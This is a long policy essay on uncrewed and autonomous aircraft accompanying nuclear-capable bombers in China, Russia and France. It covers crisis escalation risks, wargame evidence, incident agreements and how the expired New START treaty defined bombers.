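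Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, described two kinds of crewed-uncrewed teaming in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). In one, a crewed aircraft directs drones to scout, attack or guide weapons to distant targets. In the other, drones with advanced AI accompany fighters into air combat. Song said the second kind was still under development and "not yet a reality". He doesn't speak for the government, but his remark is a concession in an otherwise enthusiastic article.

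The GJ-11 is also large for a "wingman". A second commentator in the same article put its take-off weight at over ten tonnes, and Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV*, considers it closer to an expensive stealth aircraft than to the first American CCAs. China has developed a naval version, the GJ-21, which took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan* in late October 2026.

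China's official position on human control is general. Besides the 2024 statement with the United States on nuclear decisions, it has called at the United Nations for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. But under its 2018 definition, a weapon counted as fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A GJ-11 that chose its own targets would therefore not count if an operator could still recall it.

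### The flying wings at Malan

China's two largest uncrewed aircraft are known only from satellite images and from pictures on Chinese social media. Both operate from a test base near Malan, in the western region of Xinjiang. TWZ published the first image of each, one in *Massive Stealth Flying Wing Emerges At Secretive Chinese Base* and the other in *Large Stealth Flying Wing Appears At Chinese Test Base*. Outside observers coined the names "WZ-X" and "GJ-X" for them.

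| | WZ-X | GJ-X |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first known image | 14 May 2025 | 14 August 2025 |
| Estimated wingspan | 52–53 m | About 42 m |
| Pictures in flight | September 2026 | October 2025 |
| Role inferred by analysts | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, possibly long-range strike |

China's WZ-X appears to be a reconnaissance aircraft rather than a bomber, although it has about the same wingspan as a B-2. Kadidal, in *China's tailless WZ-X UAV conducts flight trials*, gives its length as about 13 m, whereas a B-2 is 21 m long. Long, slender wings on a short body suit an aircraft that stays high for many hours better than one that carries heavy bombs. Kadidal likewise infers a reconnaissance role but says the images can't confirm that the WZ-X could also attack.

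The GJ-X is more likely than the WZ-X to be a bomber. TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* assesses that it is much heavier than the WZ-X, despite its shorter wings, and could fly "very long-range heavy strike missions". The Star's *New Chinese drone spotted flying for the first time* (2025) also raised the possibility that it is a next-generation bomber. Analysts can measure its wings from overhead images with some confidence, but they can't see whether it has a weapons bay in its belly, and no photograph shows whether an operator has to approve an attack.

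Altman reported that the Chinese air force had not acknowledged either aircraft as of early December 2026. Kendall thought they might be for reconnaissance and possibly some strike missions, but said he was "a little mystified" by their purpose. There is no public evidence that either has a nuclear role.

### Russia's late bomber

Russia's long-range nuclear bombers, the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160, are crewed and carry cruise missiles. Tupolev is developing a stealthy flying wing, the PAK DA, to replace at least the Tu-95MS. In the early 2010s, Russian officials expected it to fly by about 2019 and enter service in the first half of the 2020s. By the end of the 2010s, they planned to hold official trials in 2026 and begin production in 2027. Russia doesn't appear to have announced a first flight.

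The war in Ukraine has probably made Russia's PAK DA bomber both more urgent and harder to build. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several bombers at their bases, including Tu-95s, which Russia no longer builds. But the war also takes money and engineers, and sanctions make foreign electronics harder to get. Officials have published very little about the PAK DA's autonomy.

Russia's best-known uncrewed partner is the Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a flying wing of at least 20 tonnes. It first flew in August 2019. The next month it flew with a Su-57, a crewed fighter, for more than half an hour. The defence ministry said the S-70 had extended the fighter's radar coverage so that the Su-57 could stay outside enemy defences. Officials planned the first production deliveries for 2024. The S-70 would be an obvious escort for the PAK DA, but Russia has not published a firm plan to pair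 them.

### The S-70 that had to be shot down

On 5 October 2024, people near Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, filmed one aircraft shooting down another with a missile. The downed aircraft, which fell in Ukrainian-held territory, was an S-70. The attacker was apparently a Russian fighter, possibly a Su-57.

Russia has not publicly explained what happened. Most analysts think its operators lost control of the drone and a fighter destroyed it to keep Ukraine from recovering it more or less intact. The fighter's position close behind the S-70 supports this, since a pilot that near would probably have recognised such an unusual aircraft. A friendly-fire mistake is less likely but hard to exclude.

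If operators did lose control of the S-70, the cause could have been jamming, a broken radio or a fault in the flight controls. Stored lost-link instructions can bring a drone home if its radio is jammed or broken, but not if it can no longer steer. The S-70 was flying away from safety when it should have been turning back, so any fallback it had didn't work.

The fighter had to be close to the drone already. A fighter flying at 1,200 km an hour would need four minutes to catch a drone 20 km ahead flying at 900 km an hour, and the drone would cover another 60 km in that time. Near a front line, that is too late. An air force that wants to stop stray wingmen this way has to keep a crewed fighter beside them, which removes part of the reason for having them.

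Shooting down the S-70 also failed to keep its technology secret. Ukrainian specialists collected the wreckage and reported finding Western-made electronics and the remains of a glide bomb. A self-destruct charge might have left less to study, but a fault or a forged signal could set it off beside the aircraft the drone is protecting.

### Poseidon

Russia has gone further with uncrewed nuclear weapons under water. Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. A submarine would launch it at a coastal target thousands of kilometres away. President Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018. In October 2025 he said a submarine had launched one and its reactor had run for the first time. His account is the main public evidence for the test. A few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon.

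Poseidon would be much harder to recall than a bomber. At an illustrative speed of 100 km an hour, it would take about four days to travel 10,000 km, and circumstances could change a good deal in that time. Seawater absorbs radio waves, and even the very low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines penetrate only a few tens of metres. Poseidon reportedly runs far deeper, so to receive an order to stop, it would have to come up at set times, trail an antenna or pick up a sound signal. Russia hasn't said whether it can do any of these.

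Russia's published nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. This would cover the order to launch a Poseidon but not the four days after launch. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats have accepted that human control of conventional autonomous weapons matters, but have insisted that each state should choose what form that control takes.

### France's escort for a nuclear raid

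France's Rafale is a fighter, but it does a strategic bomber's nuclear job by carrying a missile within range of its target. Ministère des Armées' *Rafale standard F5* (2024) announced that the next version, the F5, will carry the ASN4G, a nuclear missile due to enter service in the 2030s. It also announced the first development contracts for a stealthy combat drone to accompany the aircraft. The minister made the announcement on the 60th anniversary of France's nuclear air force, according to Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024). ASDNews' *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024) gives 2033 as the drone's target date.

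The ministry says that the Rafale F5 is meant for both nuclear and conventional missions and that the drone will help it get through enemy defences. The drone would support the Rafale in "first entry" missions, which open a way into defended airspace, and in air combat and attacks on air defences. The ministry doesn't state outright that the drone will fly on nuclear raids, but it probably will, because those are the missions where getting through matters most.

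In a nuclear raid, the drone would probably fly ahead, find the radars along the route, jam or attack them and help fend off fighters. The Rafale's crew would carry the nuclear missile, check that the order was authentic and launch, after which they would have no control over the missile. If it covered 1,000 km at six times the speed of sound, it would arrive in under ten minutes. The drone will be able to refuel in flight, so unlike the first American CCAs, it should be able to accompany a long raid if there are enough tankers.

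Dassault Aviation promises "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)" for the drone in *Evolve and innovate*, and Wall, in *France Moves Forward On Rafale F5, UCAV*, reports that this person will be a member of a Rafale's crew. Neither source specifies which actions, including firing the drone's own weapons, need that person's approval. A July 2026 test shows one possible division of labour. A drone from Harmattan AI detected a radar several tens of kilometres away, and a Rafale then simulated the shot, according to Clubic's *Nouvel exploit français avec un drone qui détecte un radar lointain* (2026).

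The crew of a Rafale carrying the nuclear missile would have reason not to transmit, as a stealth bomber's crew would, so the drone's controller might sit in another Rafale that carries only conventional weapons. France has not published how it would divide these duties.

Work on the Rafale F5 has sped up since the collapse of FCAS, the fighter that France had planned with Germany and Spain. *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project* (Newdick, 2026) describes new investment in both the Rafale and drone wingmen. In September 2026 the French procurement agency awarded five contracts to prepare for the F5, with full development due to start at the end of the year (Boero, 2026, *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*). On 2 November the agency delivered a Rafale fitted out as a flying laboratory for the new version (Lausson, 2026,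 *Rafale F5*).

Funding is the obvious risk. France had hoped that the United Arab Emirates would share the cost, and without that help the bill has risen to €5 billion, according to Leclerc (2026) in *« C'est fini. C'est derrière nous. »*. The drone will draw on the nEUROn, a European demonstrator that had made more than 170 test flights by 2024. That experience makes the design credible, but the 2033 date depends on a development programme that was only about to begin in full.

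### What each state discloses

| State | Nuclear-capable aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Shows the H-6N; very little on the H-20 | Shows the GJ-11; silent on the Malan aircraft | General statements, plus a description of the GJ-11's operators |
| Russia | Names the PAK DA but gives few details | Showed the S-70's early flights; silent on its loss | The president decides on nuclear use; little on what follows |
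| France | Publishes the F5's main equipment and nuclear role | Publishes the companion's jobs | Promises a person in the loop, without listing the actions |

France is the most open of the three about what it wants to build, though the United States has published far more about how it certifies nuclear aircraft. France has promised, with the United States and Britain, to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In 2019 its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons.

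Governments have good reasons to keep even strict control procedures secret. An enemy who knew how long a drone waits before turning back would know how long to jam it. Suppose a secretive state with strict controls would stay silent about them nine times out of ten, and one without them would always stay silent. An analyst who first thought the two equally likely and then heard nothing should raise the probability that the state lacks them only from 50% to about 53%.

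A public promise is somewhat better evidence, because a government faces consequences if others catch it breaking it, but outsiders can rarely check whether it has kept the promise. An air force's response to a failure can be more informative. The S-70's loss suggests that Russia was willing to destroy a valuable aircraft once it stopped responding to commands, and that its operators had no less destructive way left to stop it.

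## Could autonomy in bombers make a crisis more dangerous?

Governments use bombers to send messages as well as to drop bombs. Satellites can photograph bombers arriving at a base, the flight to a target takes hours, and the crews can turn back, so a president can threaten an attack without committing to one. In November 2013, days after China declared an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea, the United States flew two unarmed B-52s through it to show that it wouldn't obey the zone's rules.

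The B-21 is less suited to signaling in a crisis. It is hard to see, it can fly from South Dakota without first moving to a base near the crisis, and if it flew without a crew, its government would be risking money instead of people. The greater danger, though, is that an opponent mistakes an action for an attack when nobody intended one.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state commits a hostile act it didn't intend, perhaps because equipment failed. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing it is crossing a line its opponent cares about.

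### When a conventional raid looks nuclear

Radar can't show whether a B-21 is carrying conventional or nuclear weapons. If the United States sent several to destroy a Chinese air base with conventional bombs, Chinese officers would see jamming, attacks on their radars and perhaps a few brief traces of stealth aircraft heading inland. If they thought the bombers were coming for China's nuclear missiles, they might move the missiles out of their bases and put them on higher alert. American intelligence analysts might then mistake those steps for preparations to launch.

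Stealth leaves less time to correct a mistake. If a bomber flies at 900 km an hour, a radar that first detects it 400 km away gives nearly 27 minutes' warning, but one that detects it at 100 km gives less than seven. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which would make them more likely to assume an attack is real.

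Most of the danger in a crisis comes from the bomber's having both nuclear and conventional roles, and it would exist even with a full crew and no autonomy. Uncrewed escorts could add to the danger by making a bomber force look larger. In the Mitchell Institute's workshop, 32 drones shared the B-21's radar signature, so ten nuclear-capable bombers would look like 42 on radar.

However, B-52s and B-2s have flown conventional raids for decades without anyone mistaking them for a nuclear attack, though the countries they bombed had no nuclear weapons to lose. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is a better test because it destroyed several of a nuclear-armed state's nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it keeps most of its strategic warheads on missiles, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. A state with a smaller arsenal would have more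 to fear from American bombers than Russia had from Ukraine's drones.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Leaders may send an uncrewed aircraft where they wouldn't send a crew. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Opponents may also be more willing to shoot at an aircraft for the same reason if it has no crew.

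On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces had also tracked a crewed American patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard and had chosen not to fire at it. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then cancelled them shortly before they were due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

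The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the outcome to the aircraft being a drone. That is probably right, and the Iranian account suggests that the lack of a crew also made the aircraft a more attractive target. But the strikes nearly went ahead, so restraint after a drone loss can't be assumed.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an uncrewed American MQ-9 Reaper over international waters in the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One of them hit its propeller, and the Reaper's operators brought it down in the sea. The United States protested, released a video and kept flying in the region. The 2001 collision near Hainan was much harder to settle, because a Chinese pilot died and China held the EP-3's 24 American crew members for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology.

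However, having a crew aboard doesn't guarantee that the other side will be cautious. In September 2022, less than six months before the Reaper incident, a Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British reconnaissance aircraft over the same sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction.

These cases suggest that uncrewed aircraft make clashes more frequent but less severe, as Lin-Greenberg predicted in *Game of Drones*. The total danger depends on both. Suppose a government makes 100 crewed flights a year near a hostile border. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a shootdown, and half of all shootdowns lead to air strikes, it can expect air strikes about once in 20 years. If it instead makes 300 uncrewed flights a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a shootdown, and only 5% of shootdowns lead to strikes, it can expect strikes about once in seven years. These figures are invented,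 but they show that switching to uncrewed aircraft can lead to more air strikes even when each shootdown is less likely to cause one.

The effect should be stronger for escorts than for bombers. Leaders might be fairly willing to send a $30 million CCA towards a defended coast, but not a $692 million B-21, even one without a crew.

### What seven wargames can show

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how military planners respond to such losses. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a US response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

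All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and two also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, higher alert levels and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and one decided to protect future drone flights with fighter jets, which would have put crews back at risk.

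If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that these were exactly the three that lost a crew. So the difference is probably real, but seven games are too few to show how large it is. Even if half of all such teams would propose strikes after losing a drone, all four teams that lost one would decline about one time in 16.

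Lin-Greenberg therefore added a survey of 158 American officers, who chose among five responses, from doing nothing to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. The survey is better evidence of a general pattern, while the games show how people reach their decisions. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, much of the value of a game played once or twice likewise lies in showing how its players decide.

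The players' reasons suggest that the result would not apply well to a bomber, and that it applies much better to a cheap escort. One participant called the Predator, which costs about $4 million, "mostly disposable". Another said that after losing "an extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send special forces or bomb the wreckage. An uncrewed B-21 would be among the most sensitive aircraft in the world.

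Real leaders have also shown more restraint than the teams in the games that lost a crew. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. Leaders' responses to losing a crew and losing a machine may therefore differ less than the games suggest.

Newer games mostly address other questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes crisis games set up as a randomised trial to test how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against a Russia run by an off-the-shelf AI system. That game was meant to test how well the AI could play an adversary, so it offers little evidence about how a government would react to uncrewed aircraft.

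### Crossing a border by mistake

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, an airliner flying from Anchorage to Seoul, and killed all 269 people aboard. International investigators concluded that the autopilot had probably held a constant compass heading instead of following the route in the inertial navigation system. The airliner drifted north, crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and was hundreds of kilometres off course when it reached Sakhalin. Soviet officers had tracked an American reconnaissance aircraft in the area earlier that night and took the airliner for another spy flight.

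The case supports the fear that defenders who already expect hostile flights can respond to a stray aircraft with deadly force. It doesn't show that such a mistake leads to war. Although the dead included a member of Congress, the United States responded with condemnation and sanctions.

The incident is also weak evidence against autonomy. The inertial system was apparently measuring the aircraft's position correctly, but the autopilot wasn't following that system, and three people in the cockpit failed to notice for about five hours. Software that compared the planned route with the measured position could have caught the error within minutes. This is the best reply to the fear that autonomous bombers will stray across borders, since good software should make such simple mistakes rarer.

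Software is less likely to help when the position itself is wrong, as when a false satellite fix shifts a bomber's estimated position by 5 km. The bomber's computer would then show it following its planned route. A crew might still recognise a coastline or answer an interceptor's radio call, but an uncrewed bomber without a communications link might do neither. Stealth may prevent defenders from detecting the stray bomber and reacting to it, but if they first detect it well inside their territory, they have little reason to assume that it is lost.

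A nuclear-capable bomber has already attacked a nuclear power's property by mistake. In May 1999 a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because American intelligence had given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had received. China protested furiously but took no military action. The same mistake would be far harder to explain if it happened on Chinese territory during a war over Taiwan.

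### When one side's software reacts to the other's

An escort might detect that a radar is tracking it and start jamming. If an enemy drone classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires, the escort may fire back at the drone and at the radar guiding it. If each step takes ten seconds, six steps take only a minute. Both programs may be working as intended, but neither side's designers could test their program against the other's. CSIS notes that some analysts fear "flash wars" of this sort.

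RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes how the crisis grew:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. In a joint exercise, American and Japanese warships set their missile defences to work fully autonomously.
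2. China, following its AI's advice, sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot some down.
5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
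6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Fukuda's account suggests that confusion mattered at least as much, since the puzzling blockade unfolded slowly and people chose to sink the submarine. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence, and a single game is weak evidence for such claims.

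Still, the game weakens the idea that a crisis stays calm when only machines are lost. The United States and Japan had lost only an uncrewed ship and uncrewed aircraft when they sank a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to a single loss, and he accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, RAND found escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. A crewed bomber with escorts that may fire without a person's approval would be close to the second case. The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every CCA shot avoids this, provided it can be kept during radio silence. A further safeguard would be to have an escort under fire withdraw or jam unless a person orders it to shoot back.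 The Air Force would lose more escorts that way, but that seems acceptable near a nuclear power's territory.

RAND also found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, which supports the idea that an uncrewed bomber sends a weaker signal. But the game suggested that an ally or rival might not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. Both findings can be true, because a government can look just as committed to a region as before and still look less willing to fight over one aircraft.

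### Radars with two jobs

To get a bomber through, escorts may have to destroy or jam the radars in its path. Some radars and command posts serve both ordinary air defence and nuclear attack warning. If an escort destroys one of these, the country that owns it becomes less able to confirm that no nuclear attack is coming, and may also think the strike was meant to blind its warning system. Horowitz and colleagues consider unintended attacks on nuclear or dual-use command systems one of the more worrying ways conventional autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear escalation.

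Human planners could make this mistake too. Autonomy makes it more likely if a commander authorises an escort to attack any radar of a certain type in an area, because the software may identify the radar's type but not what else it is connected to. A jammer could have a similar effect without destroying anything.

A list of forbidden targets would deal with much of the problem. The large radars that detect ballistic missiles are fixed and visible on satellite images, so planners can enter their coordinates before take-off. The forbidden zone around each radar needs the same margin for navigation error as a border. The list would help much less with mobile radars and with command posts whose second role is secret.

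In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar stations that warn of ballistic missiles, near Armavir and Orsk. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring because Russia had other warning radars and satellites, and Ukraine had no nuclear missiles with which to exploit the gap in radar coverage. An American attack on the same stations would have looked much more like the start of a nuclear war.

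### How autonomy could calm a crisis

The best-supported argument that uncrewed aircraft make a crisis more stable is that losing one leaves no crew dead or captured, which gives leaders time and a reason to respond with less force. However, removing the crew does not protect people on the other side, and the argument is weaker for a bomber whose wreckage could reveal secrets.

Uncrewed aircraft could also give governments better information. A scout that stays near a border for days might confirm that enemy bombers are still on the ground, so leaders don't have to assume the worst. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance uncrewed aircraft could also relay messages if an enemy disrupted satellites, which would make it easier to recall a bomber. But the enemy may be alarmed by a scout close enough to see an airfield, because it could look like preparation for an attack.

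More information doesn't help leaders who interpret it to fit their fears. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate how close the United States was to being able to win a nuclear war. Soviet intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched what their leaders already believed, and the program's results then reinforced those beliefs. This contributed to a scare in November 1983, two months after the loss of flight 007, when Soviet leaders reportedly feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a current debate in which supporters say AI could make warning systems more accurate, while critics answer that it would have very little real data on nuclear war to learn from.

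The third argument is about whether bombers would survive a nuclear attack. A state that can certainly strike back after one has little reason to use its weapons early. Bombers parked on a runway are easy to destroy, and even B-2 crews have rarely flown for more than about 40 hours at a time. Horowitz and colleagues point to uncrewed aircraft that have flown for 80 hours. Keeping one aircraft aloft through a 30-day crisis would take 18 flights of 40 hours or nine of 80, so the longer flights would halve the number of take-offs and landings with live weapons.

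A state that fears a first strike may want uncrewed nuclear systems, even if it knows they are riskier. The United States is confident that its submarines would survive, so it can insist on crews. In 2016 Gen. Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, said of the B-21's nuclear role that he liked having "the man in the loop". A government that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first hour would weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of being unable to respond. It might also fear a coup and prefer a system that a few trusted people can control. In 2012 a Russian general said his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

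The states most likely to arm uncrewed aircraft with nuclear weapons are those under the most pressure, and they would probably launch them during a crisis. Having such aircraft might well make a state less eager to strike first. But one could also crash, stray or be hacked while carrying a nuclear weapon, at a time when all sides were watching for an attack. American policy has some influence on whether a rival takes this risk, because stealth bombers and swarms of escorts that seem able to destroy the rival's missiles give it a reason to do so.

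### Notifications, incident agreements and exercises

In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Such notices take little effort and prevent some false alarms. They don't help with a real conventional raid, because no air force will announce a stealth attack in advance.

A message sent when something has gone wrong would be more useful. If a country lost control of an uncrewed bomber or escort, it could use a hotline to send the aircraft's last known position and heading and state whether it carried weapons. The position would soon be out of date, so officers would need authority to send the message without long debate. The opponent might suspect a trick, but it could check the position on its own radar. A 1971 agreement provides a precedent by requiring the United States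 and Russia to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems.

Incident agreements set rules for encounters that are already happening. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft over the sea. But it defines aircraft as "manned", so it doesn't clearly cover a collision like the one that brought down the Reaper. In principle, extending it to uncrewed aircraft would be fairly simple. The two sides would have to agree on how close a fighter may fly and how it could contact whoever controls the drone. If the drone answered on the international distress frequency, there would be less excuse for treating it as a target.

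The Air Force could also keep uncrewed escorts out of nuclear exercises, so that a bomber flying with escorts would look conventional. This would make most flights less alarming, but a bomber without escorts would become much more alarming. Suppose an opponent thinks that 5% of bomber flights in a crisis are nuclear, and has learned that 90% of conventional flights have escorts but only 10% of nuclear ones do. When it sees escorts, it should lower its estimate from 5% to about 0.6%. When it sees none, it should raise its estimate to about 32%.

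The rule would also show an enemy which bombers mattered most, and it would keep crews from practicing nuclear missions with escorts, which they might want on a real one. An opponent could reasonably expect the Air Force to drop the rule in a real war. And if France uses its planned drone on nuclear raids, a drone escort would not be a sign that a Rafale's mission was non-nuclear. Keeping escorts out of nuclear exercises is sensible while CCAs are new, but it is a weak long-term safeguard.

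### What New START counted, and what ended with it

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, a combined 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, and a combined 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

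The treaty counted the actual warheads on missiles but only one for each bomber, however many it could carry. Twenty B-52s, each able to carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, counted as 20 warheads, although they could deliver 400. Negotiators accepted this because neither side kept weapons aboard its bombers from day to day. They also considered bombers stabilising because they were too slow for a surprise first strike. That reasoning applies less well to a stealth bomber that defenders detect only minutes from its target.

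A "heavy bomber" was a bomber with a range of more than 8,000 km, or one equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. A bomber had to be an airplane, an airplane had to be an aircraft, and an aircraft was "any manned machine" that the air could support. The 1991 START treaty had used the same words, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an American commentary on that treaty. Read literally, these definitions left out a bomber built to fly only without a crew. It wouldn't clearly have been a cruise missile either, because the commentary separates cruise missiles from "remotely piloted airplanes". The likely results, by inference from the text, are:

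| Aircraft | Would New START have counted it? |
|---|---|
| B-21 equipped for nuclear weapons | Yes, as one bomber and one warhead |
| The same B-21 flying with an empty cockpit | Probably, because it can carry a crew |
| B-21 equipped only for conventional weapons | No, if it differed observably from the nuclear version |
| Nuclear bomber built to fly only without a crew | Arguably not |
| CCA with conventional weapons | No |

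The rule about observable differences could help address the fear that an opponent will mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one. A state could convert some of its bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and inspectors or satellites could confirm the change. The United States did this with the B-1B. It could do the same with part of the B-21 fleet and send only those aircraft on conventional raids near a nuclear power. That would reassure an opponent who knew which aircraft were coming, but a radar operator who saw only a faint trace could not tell one kind of B-21 from the other.

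Much of New START had stopped working before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after which the two sides stopped exchanging most of their data. The expiry then removed the binding limits, the shared definitions, and the legal basis for resuming inspections, of which the treaty allowed up to 18 a year. It also ended the commission where either side could have asked how the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon, such as an uncrewed bomber.

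A new treaty could cover uncrewed nuclear bombers by dropping the word "manned" and counting any aircraft with the range or weapons of a heavy bomber. Negotiators should do this before anyone builds one, because neither side would yet have one to protect from limits. Limiting autonomy itself would be much harder, because a software update could change what an escort is allowed to attack soon after inspectors left. New START also did not include China, the opponent in most of the scenarios American planners use to justify uncrewed escorts.
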